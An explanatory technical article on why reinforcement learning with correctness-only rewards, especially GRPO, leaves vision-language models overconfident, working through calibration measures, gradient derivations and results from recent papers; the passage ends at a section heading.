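# Why reinforcement learning on correct answers leaves vision-language models overconfident, and what has been tried against it

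## What is overconfidence in a vision-language model, and how is it measured?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text and answers in text. It is overconfident when its average confidence in its answers is higher than the share it gets right. If it gives each of a hundred answers 90% confidence and sixty are right, it is overconfident by thirty percentage points. Developers now commonly finish training these models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. This raises accuracy but often leaves the models overconfident.

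*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) gives a typical example. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, was shown a picture of a train at a station and asked what could be inferred about the station's age. The model wrote that the train looked modern and had contemporary doors, so the station was probably recent too. It chose "built within the last decade" and put its confidence at 90 out of 100. The correct answer was that the station is old. Every step of the reasoning reads smoothly, but the model had inferred the station's age from the train's.

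The confidence number matters because other parts of a system act on it. A system may abstain, withholding any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 80, the answer about the station would reach the user. A system may also route low-confidence questions to a larger model or a human, as *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes. Or it may rerank, sampling several answers to one question and keeping the one with the highest confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tests reranking on text-only models.

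### The model and its training

In a vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, and a small connecting network passes these to a language model. The language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. An answer can be wrong because the model misread the picture, or because it reasoned badly from a correct reading. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) points out that a single confidence number doesn't distinguish between these two sources of error.

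Reinforcement learning happens after pre-training. The model receives a question with a known answer and writes out its reasoning and a final answer. A program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, regardless of the model's confidence. This is the correctness-only reward, and training on it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A rollout is one complete sampled response, including the reasoning, the answer and, if the prompt asks for it, the confidence.

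The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics in *DeepSeekMath*. Earlier methods trained a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward a response should earn, and then judged each response against that prediction. GRPO drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the yardstick. Rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

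$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation.

If six rollouts in a group of eight (the size that both Cui and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues use) are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If only two are right, each right rollout has +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage of larger magnitude. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations therefore add a small constant to $\sigma$, as *AgentMath* (2025) does for a text-only model. The advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that question.

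The training step then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of the rollout under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less so. The clipping removes the incentive to push further once the ratio has moved more than $\epsilon$ in the favoured direction. Some versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Cui and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues keep that penalty, while Damani and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues leave it out. In all of these versions the advantage starts out as one number for the whole rollout, so the reasoning, the answer and any confidence figure at the end share the same push.

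### Two numbers that go by the name of confidence

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is a number that the model writes as its chance of being right. Cui and colleagues prompt the model to give its reasoning, then its answer, then exactly one decimal number between 0.0 and 1.0. Other researchers ask for a whole number from 0 to 10. In both cases, the model samples the number token by token, like the rest of its response.

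Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it gives. Nobody has to ask for it, but one needs access to the model's output probabilities. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, compute it for multiple-choice questions about images. They take the log-probability $z_k$ of each option letter at the position of the answer and normalise over the $K$ options:

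$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For a multiple-choice answer, the confidence is the probability $p_k$ of the chosen letter. Definitions differ for longer answers. Damani and colleagues average the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which studies text-only mathematics, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the sequence. Two papers can therefore report very different quantities as "token confidence". For a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, the average is 0.99 and the product is 0.13.

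### Calibration and its measures

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at confidence 0.8 are right, and likewise at every other level. Glenn Brier proposed a score for probabilistic forecasts in a meteorology journal in 1950. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues brought the subject into deep learning with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Well before anyone trained language models on correctness rewards, they found that miscalibration got worse even as classification error fell.

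A vision-language model's calibration depends on the questions it is tested on and the condition of the images. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to the parts of images that held the key evidence. Accuracy dropped sharply while mean confidence stayed almost flat. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy on clean images can therefore be badly overconfident on noisy ones.

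A reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) includes these diagrams because they show the whole range of confidence, which a single score cannot.

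Most papers report single scores, and ten invented answers are enough to show how these scores work. Five have a confidence of 0.9, three have 0.7 and two have 0.3.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy in bin | Confidence minus accuracy | Share of answers × size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.37 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.04 |

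Five of the ten are right, so accuracy is 0.50. Mean confidence is 0.72.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each and without regard to sign:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} w_b\,\lvert a_b - c_b\rvert$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of answers in bin $b$, $a_b$ their accuracy and $c_b$ their mean confidence. For the ten answers, the ECE is 0.15 + 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.30. The result depends on the bins. With all ten answers in one bin, the ECE falls to 0.22, the difference between the mean confidence of 0.72 and the accuracy of 0.50, because the underconfident pair now offsets some of the overconfidence in the other answers. Damani and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues use ten bins, while Yaldiz and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

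The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Under the Brier score, a wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence adds a penalty of 0.81, while one given with 0.3 confidence adds only 0.09. The penalties for the ten answers sum to 3.30, for an average score of 0.33, and the two wrong answers at 0.9 account for nearly half of the total. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true chance of being right.

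AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their level. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as one half. The example has five right and five wrong answers, which make 25 pairs. The three right answers at 0.9 each beat three wrong ones and tie with two, scoring 4 points each. The right answer at 0.7 scores 2, and the one at 0.3 scores a half. The total is 14.5 out of 25, or 0.58, which is not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

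None of these scores can replace the others. If the model had written 0.5 beside all ten answers, its ECE would be exactly zero and its Brier score 0.25, both better than before. Yet its AUROC would be 0.5, and a system that routes doubtful answers to a person would have no way to pick them out. Halving every confidence in the table, by contrast, would change both ECE and the Brier score but leave AUROC at 0.58, because the order of the answers would stay the same.

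### How to read a reported ECE

ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, which matters especially in research on reinforcement learning, where training is supposed to raise accuracy. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1, all its answers fall into a single bin and ECE equals 1 minus accuracy. Training that raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 75% then lowers ECE from 0.40 to 0.25, even though the model still gives its wrong answers a confidence of 1.

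Yaldiz and colleagues saw something similar in text-only experiments. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7% and ECE fell from 29.9 to 24.4 points, but the histograms of confidence hardly changed, with most predictions still near 1. They attribute the lower ECE largely to the gain in accuracy.

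A reader without the histograms can run a rough check by adding accuracy to ECE. Absolute gaps are never smaller than signed ones, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ \ge\ \sum_b w_b\,(c_b - a_b) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

and mean confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE. When no bin is underconfident, the two sides are equal and the sum simply is the mean confidence. In the ten-answer example the sum is 0.80 against a true mean of 0.72, and the excess of 0.08 is twice what the underconfident bin contributed.

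For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy plus ECE was 97.4 before GRPO and 98.1 after it. Nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, so mean confidence stayed about the same. Yaldiz and colleagues also trained the same model by supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the correct answer instead of rewarding its own attempts. Accuracy was then 68.6% and ECE 7.4 points, so mean confidence was at most 76%, which means the model did become less certain.

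If all the calibration error is overconfidence, accuracy plus ECE equals mean confidence, which cannot exceed 1. A higher sum therefore means that overconfidence alone cannot explain the figures. Xiao and colleagues report stated confidence for Qwen3-VL-4B, before any training of their own, over thirteen benchmarks with images. Average accuracy is 0.516, ECE 0.421 and AUROC 0.524. Accuracy and ECE add up to 0.937, which fits their description of the model as severely overconfident. But on Geo3K, a set of school geometry problems, accuracy is 0.514 and ECE 0.773, which add up to 1.287. For the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, even the averages, 0.610 and 0.401, add up to slightly more than 1. Either many of the answers behind these figures were underconfident, or accuracy and ECE were calculated from different sets of responses, which could happen if some responses contained no readable confidence.

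Missing numbers probably also affect Dang and colleagues' comparison of token-probability confidence and stated confidence. They tested seven vision-language models on the same multiple-choice questions, with the models giving an option letter and no long reasoning. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, token-probability confidence separated right from wrong answers well in every model, with AUROC between 0.86 and 0.91. For stated confidence, AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.78. The gap was widest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose ECE was 0.04 by token probability and 0.38 by stated confidence. Overconfidence alone can't explain the second figure, because the precision-recall figures in the same table imply an accuracy of about 0.88, and the model's average confidence would have to be well above 1. A more likely explanation is that Dang and colleagues enter a confidence of 50 out of 100 whenever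 a response leaves the number out. A model that is right 88% of the time with 0.5 beside every answer would have an ECE of 0.38 and an AUROC of 0.5, very near what they found. The model's stated confidence was therefore useless for ranking answers in that test, but possibly because the numbers were missing. On the much harder MMMU-Pro, stated confidence did better than token probability for InternVL2.5-4B, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.32.

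Ma and colleagues propose a measure that at least keeps the two directions of error apart. Their positive calibration error, or PCE, is ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \sum_{b:\,c_b > a_b} w_b\,(c_b - a_b)$$

For the ten answers, PCE is 0.15 + 0.11 = 0.26, because it leaves out the underconfident pair. PCE was introduced because ECE may fall during reinforcement learning simply because accuracy improves. It solves that problem only partly, since when every confidence is 1, PCE also equals 1 minus accuracy and falls just as ECE does when the model gets more questions right. PCE does show that the remaining error is overconfidence, but one still needs the mean confidence or a histogram of confidences to tell whether confidence itself has changed.

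### Confidence and the reasoning behind it

These scores all compare confidence with outcomes, but they don't measure where the confidence came from. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) show why this could matter in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B interrupts its own reasoning six times with phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", reaches a wrong answer and rates its confidence 9 out of 10. To see how common this was, they cut the reasoning off just before each such phrase and again after the sentence that followed, held the answer fixed and read out the confidence both times. Confidence changed by at most 0.02 in 78.5% of cases and showed no general tendency to fall.

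They then compared a model's confidence with and without access to its own reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the reasoning raised confidence by 0.079 on average. After training with the method of Xiao and colleagues, which aims at calibration, ECE fell from 0.402 to 0.081 and AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.768, but the reasoning's contribution to confidence fell to −0.018. The model never has its reasoning blocked in ordinary use, so this small negative value is probably best treated as about zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model can still reach a low ECE by learning how often it tends to be right on questions of a given difficulty, without checking whether it read the particular image correctly.

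## Why does a correctness-only reward not penalise confident errors?

Because a correctness-only reward ignores stated confidence, a model cannot earn more by stating an honest figure.

### The expected reward is the same at every confidence

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the model states confidence $c$ beside it. The model receives 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is

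$$E(c,p) = p\cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial c} = 0$$

A correctness-only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.6 whether the model states a confidence of 0.6, 0.99 or 0.05.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, place this result in a general theory. They let the reward vary with confidence, paying $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one, so that $E(c,p) = p f(c) + (1-p) g(c)$. If honesty is to be a best policy, the slope of $E$ must be zero at $c = p$ for every $p$. This ties the two functions together. There must be a single function $h$ with $f'(c) = (c-1)h(c)$ and $g'(c) = c\,h(c)$, and substituting these gives

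$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial c} = (c-p)\,h(c)$$

When $h$ is negative, the expected reward rises as $c$ approaches $p$ from below and falls once $c$ passes it, so only the honest report, $c = p$, maximises expected reward. Under a correctness-only reward, $f$ and $g$ are the constants 1 and 0, so $h$ is zero everywhere and every value of $c$ earns the same expected reward. The reward lost by misreporting, $E(p,p) - E(c,p)$, which Tan and colleagues call the miscalibration penalty, is therefore always zero.

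### Eight answers to one question

The advantages that GRPO calculates don't depend on confidence either. If a group of eight rollouts for one question has five right answers and three wrong ones, the mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} = 0.484$.

| Rollout | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five right answers | any | 1 | +0.775 |
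| Wrong answer | 0.95 | 0 | −1.291 |
| Wrong answer | 0.90 | 0 | −1.291 |
| Wrong answer | 0.30 | 0 | −1.291 |

A system that withholds answers below a confidence of 0.80 would show the user the first two errors but not the third. Training treats all three alike. Changing the 0.95 to 0.05 would not change any number in the last column.

In GRPO, the advantage of a wrong answer depends only on how the other rollouts did. A single wrong answer among eight has an advantage of −2.65, but if seven of the eight are wrong, each has −0.38. If a model states a confidence of 0.95 on every question, that is close to its accuracy on a question it gets right seven times in eight, but far too high on one it gets right once in eight. Yet GRPO pushes each wrong answer down seven times as hard on the first question, where the stated confidence was more accurate.

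### The confidence tokens receive no push on average

One objection to this argument is that a correctness-only reward seems to penalise confident errors. A wrong rollout with a stated confidence of 0.95 has a negative advantage, which makes every token in the rollout less probable, including the tokens that spell "0.95".

It cancels out, provided the model writes its confidence after its answer. Let $x$ be the prompt, including the image, $u$ the reasoning and answer, and $s$ the confidence that follows. The probability of the rollout splits into two factors, so its logarithm splits into two terms:

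$$\log \pi(u,s \mid x) = \log \pi(u \mid x) + \log \pi(s \mid x,u)$$

The training step multiplies the gradient of each term by the advantage $A$. By the time the model begins to write $s$, its answer is fixed, and the other seven rewards don't depend on $s$ either. The advantage is therefore the same number whichever confidence the model goes on to write. Averaged over the confidences it might write, the second term contributes

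$$\sum_s \pi(s \mid x,u)\, A\, \nabla \log \pi(s \mid x,u) = A\, \nabla \sum_s \pi(s \mid x,u) = A\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The middle step uses the fact that $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$, and the last that probabilities always sum to 1.

For example, suppose that after a certain wrong answer the model writes "0.9" with probability 0.8 and "0.3" with probability 0.2. Let $z$ be the raw score the network gives "0.9" relative to "0.3", so raising $z$ makes "0.9" more likely. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is 0.2 when the model writes "0.9" and −0.8 when it writes "0.3". Multiplying by the advantage of −1.291 from the table gives an update to $z$ of −0.258 for "0.9" and +1.033 for "0.3". The decrease is a quarter the size of the increase but happens four times as often, so the updates cancel on average: $0.8 \times (-0.258) + 0.2 \times 1.033 = 0$. After a right answer,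 the signs reverse and the average is still zero.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, describe the same kind of gradient estimate for methods that do score the stated confidence. In those methods, the multiplier contains a calibration loss that varies with the stated number, so the sum no longer vanishes and training can favour some numbers over others. They write that under the correctness-only reward, "nothing in the objective pushes a confident error down".

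### What changes if the confidence comes first

If the model writes its confidence before its answer, the advantage can depend on the confidence, because the answer is conditioned on it. Suppose the model again writes "0.9" with probability 0.8, then answers correctly 70% of the time after "0.9" and 50% of the time after "0.3". Using the raw reward as the multiplier, the average update to $z$ is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.7 - 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = +0.032$. Training makes "0.9" more common because better answers follow it, even though the calibrated figure would be 0.7. If better answers followed "0.3", training would favour that number instead. The reward does not depend on whether the stated confidence matches the accuracy in either case.

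In their main experiments, Cui and colleagues (working with images) and Tan and colleagues and Fan and colleagues (both working with text only) prompt the model to state its confidence after its answer. Damani and colleagues, also working with text only, trained their correctness-only model without a confidence field and asked for a number only at evaluation. Their training had no confidence tokens to update, so any change in the confidence the model later stated must have come from training on its reasoning and answers.

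### Other ways for confidence to move

The zero applies to the average direct push on the confidence tokens. Confidence can still change during training, for several reasons.

A correctness-only reward can change a model's stated confidence mainly because the same network weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the confidence. An update that makes a successful line of reasoning more probable also changes the calculation behind the confidence figure. That figure also depends on the preceding text, so a model that learns to reason in a more assured style may then state higher confidence. Fan and colleagues found signs that training on uncertainty can also affect the answers. In their method, the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty after the answer, and training rewards that analysis separately. When they withheld this reward, in a single training run per domain, answer accuracy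 fell in both mathematics and code.

Sampling noise also moves the confidence. A real batch contains a limited number of rollouts, so the pushes in the example above rarely cancel exactly. A reward that scores calibration would tend to correct this drift in later updates, but a correctness-only reward does not, so two training runs that differ only in their random seed could end up with different levels of confidence. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, three times with each method. On code, the ECE was 0.182 ± 0.070 after correctness-only GRPO and 0.075 ± 0.005 with the method of Damani and colleagues, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward. The wider spread under correctness-only GRPO is what we would expect if nothing corrects the drift, although three runs are few and the difference in spread was smaller in mathematics (±0.027 for correctness-only GRPO against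 ±0.012 with the Brier penalty).

Details of the optimiser have smaller effects. When a batch is reused for further gradient steps, clipping removes the incentive for some tokens but not others. Which tokens it affects depends partly on the confidence the model wrote, so the cancellation is no longer exact. The version of GRPO that Fan and colleagues present also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. This slightly favours short text after right answers and long text after wrong ones, including any discussion of uncertainty.

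Many training runs also add terms unrelated to correctness. Cui and colleagues use a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. This penalty affects the confidence tokens, but it pulls them towards what the reference model would produce. If the reference model was overconfident, the penalty helps to keep the trained model overconfident. Tan and colleagues give a separate reward for writing a valid confidence, in their case a whole number from 0 to 100. This trains the model to supply a number but doesn't favour any particular one.

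### When all eight answers are wrong

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and each states a confidence of 0.99. Their Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible. Because all eight rewards are equal, the advantages are zero, so the reward changes neither the answers nor the confidence. The same is true if all eight state a confidence of 0.05, which would be nearly perfect calibration.

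On hard questions, all eight rollouts in a group are often wrong. If the rollouts are independent and each has a chance $p$ of being right, this happens with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 17% when $p$ is 0.2, 43% when it is 0.1 and 66% when it is 0.05. A model that is confident about everything is most overconfident on hard questions, which are also the questions it most often learns nothing from.

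### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Damani and colleagues note that a correctness-only reward is the same for a confident right answer as for a lucky guess, and the same for abstaining as for an error. They conclude that it "incentivizes overconfident guessing". That phrase combines three claims: the reward does not penalise confident errors, it favours guessing over abstaining, and it raises the model's confidence. The derivation above establishes only the first, and the other two need separate arguments.

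The preference for guessing follows from the reward. A guess with probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p$, while "I don't know" gets 0 because it does not match the known answer. Guessing therefore has a higher average reward whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a random choice among four options averages 0.25.

An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows how much a model can gain this way. They used HotpotQA, a text-only dataset in which the model answers questions from a set of passages, and removed both relevant passages from about a third of the questions. After correctness-only training, Qwen2.5-3B still got 21% of these questions right, whereas it would have earned no reward for declining to answer them.

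Discouraging guesses requires a penalty for being wrong. Tan and colleagues discuss a scheme by Kalai and colleagues that pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, if } p > t$$

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a guess among four options loses 2 points on average. The correctness-only reward is the case $t = 0$, where abstaining never scores higher than answering.

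A correctness-only reward favours guessing, but it does not depend on the confidence the model reports. A model that guesses among four options and accurately reports 0.25 confidence earns the same reward, on average, as one that guesses and reports 0.95.

A correctness-only reward can leave confident errors unpenalised without pushing stated confidence up. Its miscalibration penalty is zero for both overconfidence and underconfidence, so Tan and colleagues conclude that it is biased towards neither. They still put it at the overconfident end of their spectrum of rewards, because a family of rewards that favour overconfidence approaches it in the limit. This is a weak reason, since other families approach it too. For example, subtracting $k$ times the squared error of the confidence from the correctness reward gives a reward with no bias in either direction, which also becomes the correctness-only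 reward as $k$ shrinks to zero.

A correctness-only reward does affect confidence measured by token probabilities. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on training a decision model, points out that expected reward is largest when the model puts all its probability on one option.

### Does stated confidence rise in practice?

A correctness-only reward does not push stated confidence up or down, so only experiments can show how it changes during training. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to follow the output format, then trained it on two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. They report accuracy minus mean confidence, from which mean confidence can be calculated. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and code. Their results give only an upper limit on mean confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE. All of these models are text-only.

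| Training | Accuracy before → after | Mean confidence before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, BigMath | 0.250 → 0.674 | 0.952 → 0.991 | 0.596 → 0.528 |
| Tan and colleagues, DeepMath-103K | 0.163 → 0.424 | 0.927 → 0.992 | 0.573 → 0.503 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 0.439 → 0.706 | at most 0.911 → at most 0.905 | 0.644 → 0.775 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 0.455 → 0.581 | at most 0.873 → at most 0.763 | 0.690 → 0.753 |

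In Tan and colleagues' training runs, confidence rose almost to its maximum. It had been only weakly related to correctness before training, and most of that relation disappeared. On BigMath, the trained model's mean confidence was 0.995 on easy questions and 0.987 on hard ones, although its accuracy was 95% on the easy questions and 32% on the hard ones. The model was still less overconfident overall than before training, because its accuracy had risen far more than its confidence.

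Fan and colleagues got different results. In mathematics, the upper limit hardly moved. On code, mean confidence fell by about 11 points or more if nearly all of the starting model's calibration error was overconfidence. In both domains, stated confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The experiments differ in model, prompt and training set-up, so they cannot show which of these determines whether confidence rises or falls. They do show that the reward does not necessarily raise stated confidence.

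One known cause of overconfidence is the optimiser. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained language models to predict the probability of chance events, using a reward based on the log-likelihood of what happened. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO or RLOO on the same reward were well calibrated. Bereket and Leskovec traced the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

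In their experiments the reward depends on the predicted probability, so changing how the algorithm scales rewards can change which probability it favours. When the reward ignores the stated confidence, its direct effect on that confidence averages zero, with or without the division. Tan and colleagues left the division out to avoid this bias, and stated confidence still rose. Something else must have raised it, most plausibly changes to the weights that produce both the stated confidence and the rest of the response.

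### Nothing ties confidence to the quality of the image

Cui and colleagues point out that the correctness-only reward lacks a second signal, specific to models that take images. A model's confidence should fall when an image is blurred or noisy, because the image then supports an answer less well, but the reward does not encourage this.

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on a clear photograph and 37.5% of the time on a foggy version of it. Its expected reward falls from 0.75 to 0.375, but neither value depends on the confidence the model states. The model therefore gains nothing by stating a confidence of 0.9 for the clear photograph and 0.4 for the foggy one.

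Adding foggy pictures to the training data does not solve the problem. GRPO compares rollouts only within one prompt, and the clear and foggy versions of the photograph are separate prompts, so it never compares the confidence stated for one with the confidence stated for the other. In a typical group of eight rollouts, six answers are right for the clear version and three for the foggy one. A right answer then has an advantage of +0.58 on the clear version and +1.29 on the foggy one. Training therefore reinforces the right answer on the foggy version more strongly, along with whatever confidence the model wrote after it, even though the model may have been right by luck.

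Cui and colleagues base a training method on these missing comparisons. As a baseline, they trained three vision-language models with the correctness-only reward and tested them on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with clean images and with images corrupted by noise, fog, compression and other damage. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy fell from 0.527 on clean images to 0.500 on severely corrupted ones, while ECE rose from 0.319 to 0.342. The upper limit on mean confidence, which is accuracy plus ECE, therefore went from 0.846 to 0.842. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy fell from 0.630 to 0.618 and the limit went from 0.953 to 0.958.

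These figures fit the argument but are only a weak test of it. Severe corruption lowered the models' accuracy by less than three points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have lowered its confidence very little. The corruptions may have left the important details readable, or the models may have answered many questions from the text alone. The noise test by Du, Wang and colleagues was more demanding because it damaged the key evidence, and confidence still barely moved. Cui and colleagues also give no figures for the same models before reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from their results whether correctness-only training made confidence less sensitive to the image or whether it was already this insensitive.

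## What does correctness-only training do to the model's token probabilities?

A correctness-only reward ignores the confidence a model states, but it does depend on the probabilities with which the model chooses its answers. For a single question, the expected reward is the total probability of all the responses that end in the right answer:

$$J = \sum_{y \in Y^+} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any image, and $Y^+$ is the set of correct responses. Training can raise $J$ only by moving probability onto correct responses, so it directly changes the model's confidence as measured by token probabilities.

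### Certainty is one of the optima

Some training objectives include a term that rewards entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Ma and colleagues state as a proposition that, without such a term, any policy that maximises $J$ puts all its probability on a single correct response.

The paper's appendix shows that this claim is too strong. Any distribution that gives wrong responses zero probability has an expected reward of 1, so putting all probability on one correct response is not the only optimum. For example, a model that writes a hundred different correct solutions, each with probability 0.01, scores as well as one that always writes the same correct solution.

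At any of these optima the model always answers the question correctly, so its certainty isn't overconfidence. The proof treats each question separately, and assumes that the model can produce any distribution over responses and that training reaches the maximum. A real network uses the same weights for every question, and the proposition doesn't cover questions outside the training set. Ma and colleagues extend it with a continuity argument. The network's raw scores change smoothly with the input, so near-certainty on a training question carries over to very similar inputs, even ones with a different correct answer. Confident errors are therefore possible on unseen questions, but we can't infer from this argument how common they are.

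### When the image does not settle the answer

Certainty can also be wrong on the training questions themselves. Suppose a model cannot tell a 3 from an 8 in a set of blurred photographs, 70% of which show an 8. It answers "8" with the same probability $q$ for all of them. Its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Supervised training instead minimises cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Here that is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. The reward favours a model that is 100% confident and 70% accurate, while cross-entropy favours one whose confidence matches the evidence. The second model could be just as accurate in use by always giving the likelier digit. But reinforcement learning rewards sampled answers, and with $q = 0.7$ only 58% of those would be right.

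Yaldiz and colleagues make a related argument that even if a model started out calibrated, with a probability of 0.7 on the right label, every rewarded response would push that probability higher. They have not tested this, and their argument leaves out similar questions on which the same label is wrong, where training lowers its probability. In the blurred-digit example, the model still drifts towards certainty because 8 is right more often than 3, so the two effects don't cancel.

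### How fast does training correct a confident error?

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one probability $p$. If $z_R$ and $z_W$ are the raw scores of the right and wrong answers, then

$$p = \frac{e^{z_R}}{e^{z_R}+e^{z_W}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial z_R} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z_R} = 1-p$$

The middle expression is the size of the gradient that expected reward gives the right answer's logit, and the last is the size of the gradient from cross-entropy. If the model puts probability 0.99 on the wrong answer, $p$ is 0.01, so the expected-reward gradient is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and the cross-entropy gradient is 0.99. Expected reward corrects this confident error a hundredth as strongly as cross-entropy does, because reinforcement learning trains on sampled answers and the right one appears in only about one sample in a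 hundred.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which in a large group is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that this changes the weight on the update from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Probability of the right answer | Expected reward | GRPO, large group | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.99 |
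| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0995 | 0.01 |

With a large group, GRPO corrects the confident error ten times as strongly as plain expected reward, but only a tenth as strongly as cross-entropy. But groups are usually small. With eight rollouts and $p = 0.01$, all eight are wrong 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the question. Averaged over groups of eight, the push toward the correct answer is about 0.026, less than three times that of plain expected reward.

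In the bottom row, where the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, GRPO pushes that probability up about ten times as hard as cross-entropy does. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out this extra weight on very easy questions and suggests that it may be one reason models lose variety in their answers during training.

The same paper tests the slow correction of errors on ResNet-50, an image classifier that produces no text. With a reward of 1 for the right class, plain reinforcement learning made almost no progress from a low starting accuracy, even with many samples per image, while cross-entropy training improved steadily. The paper's method, which divides the advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, came close to cross-entropy when it had enough samples. The experiment measured accuracy but not calibration.

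### What happens during training on text

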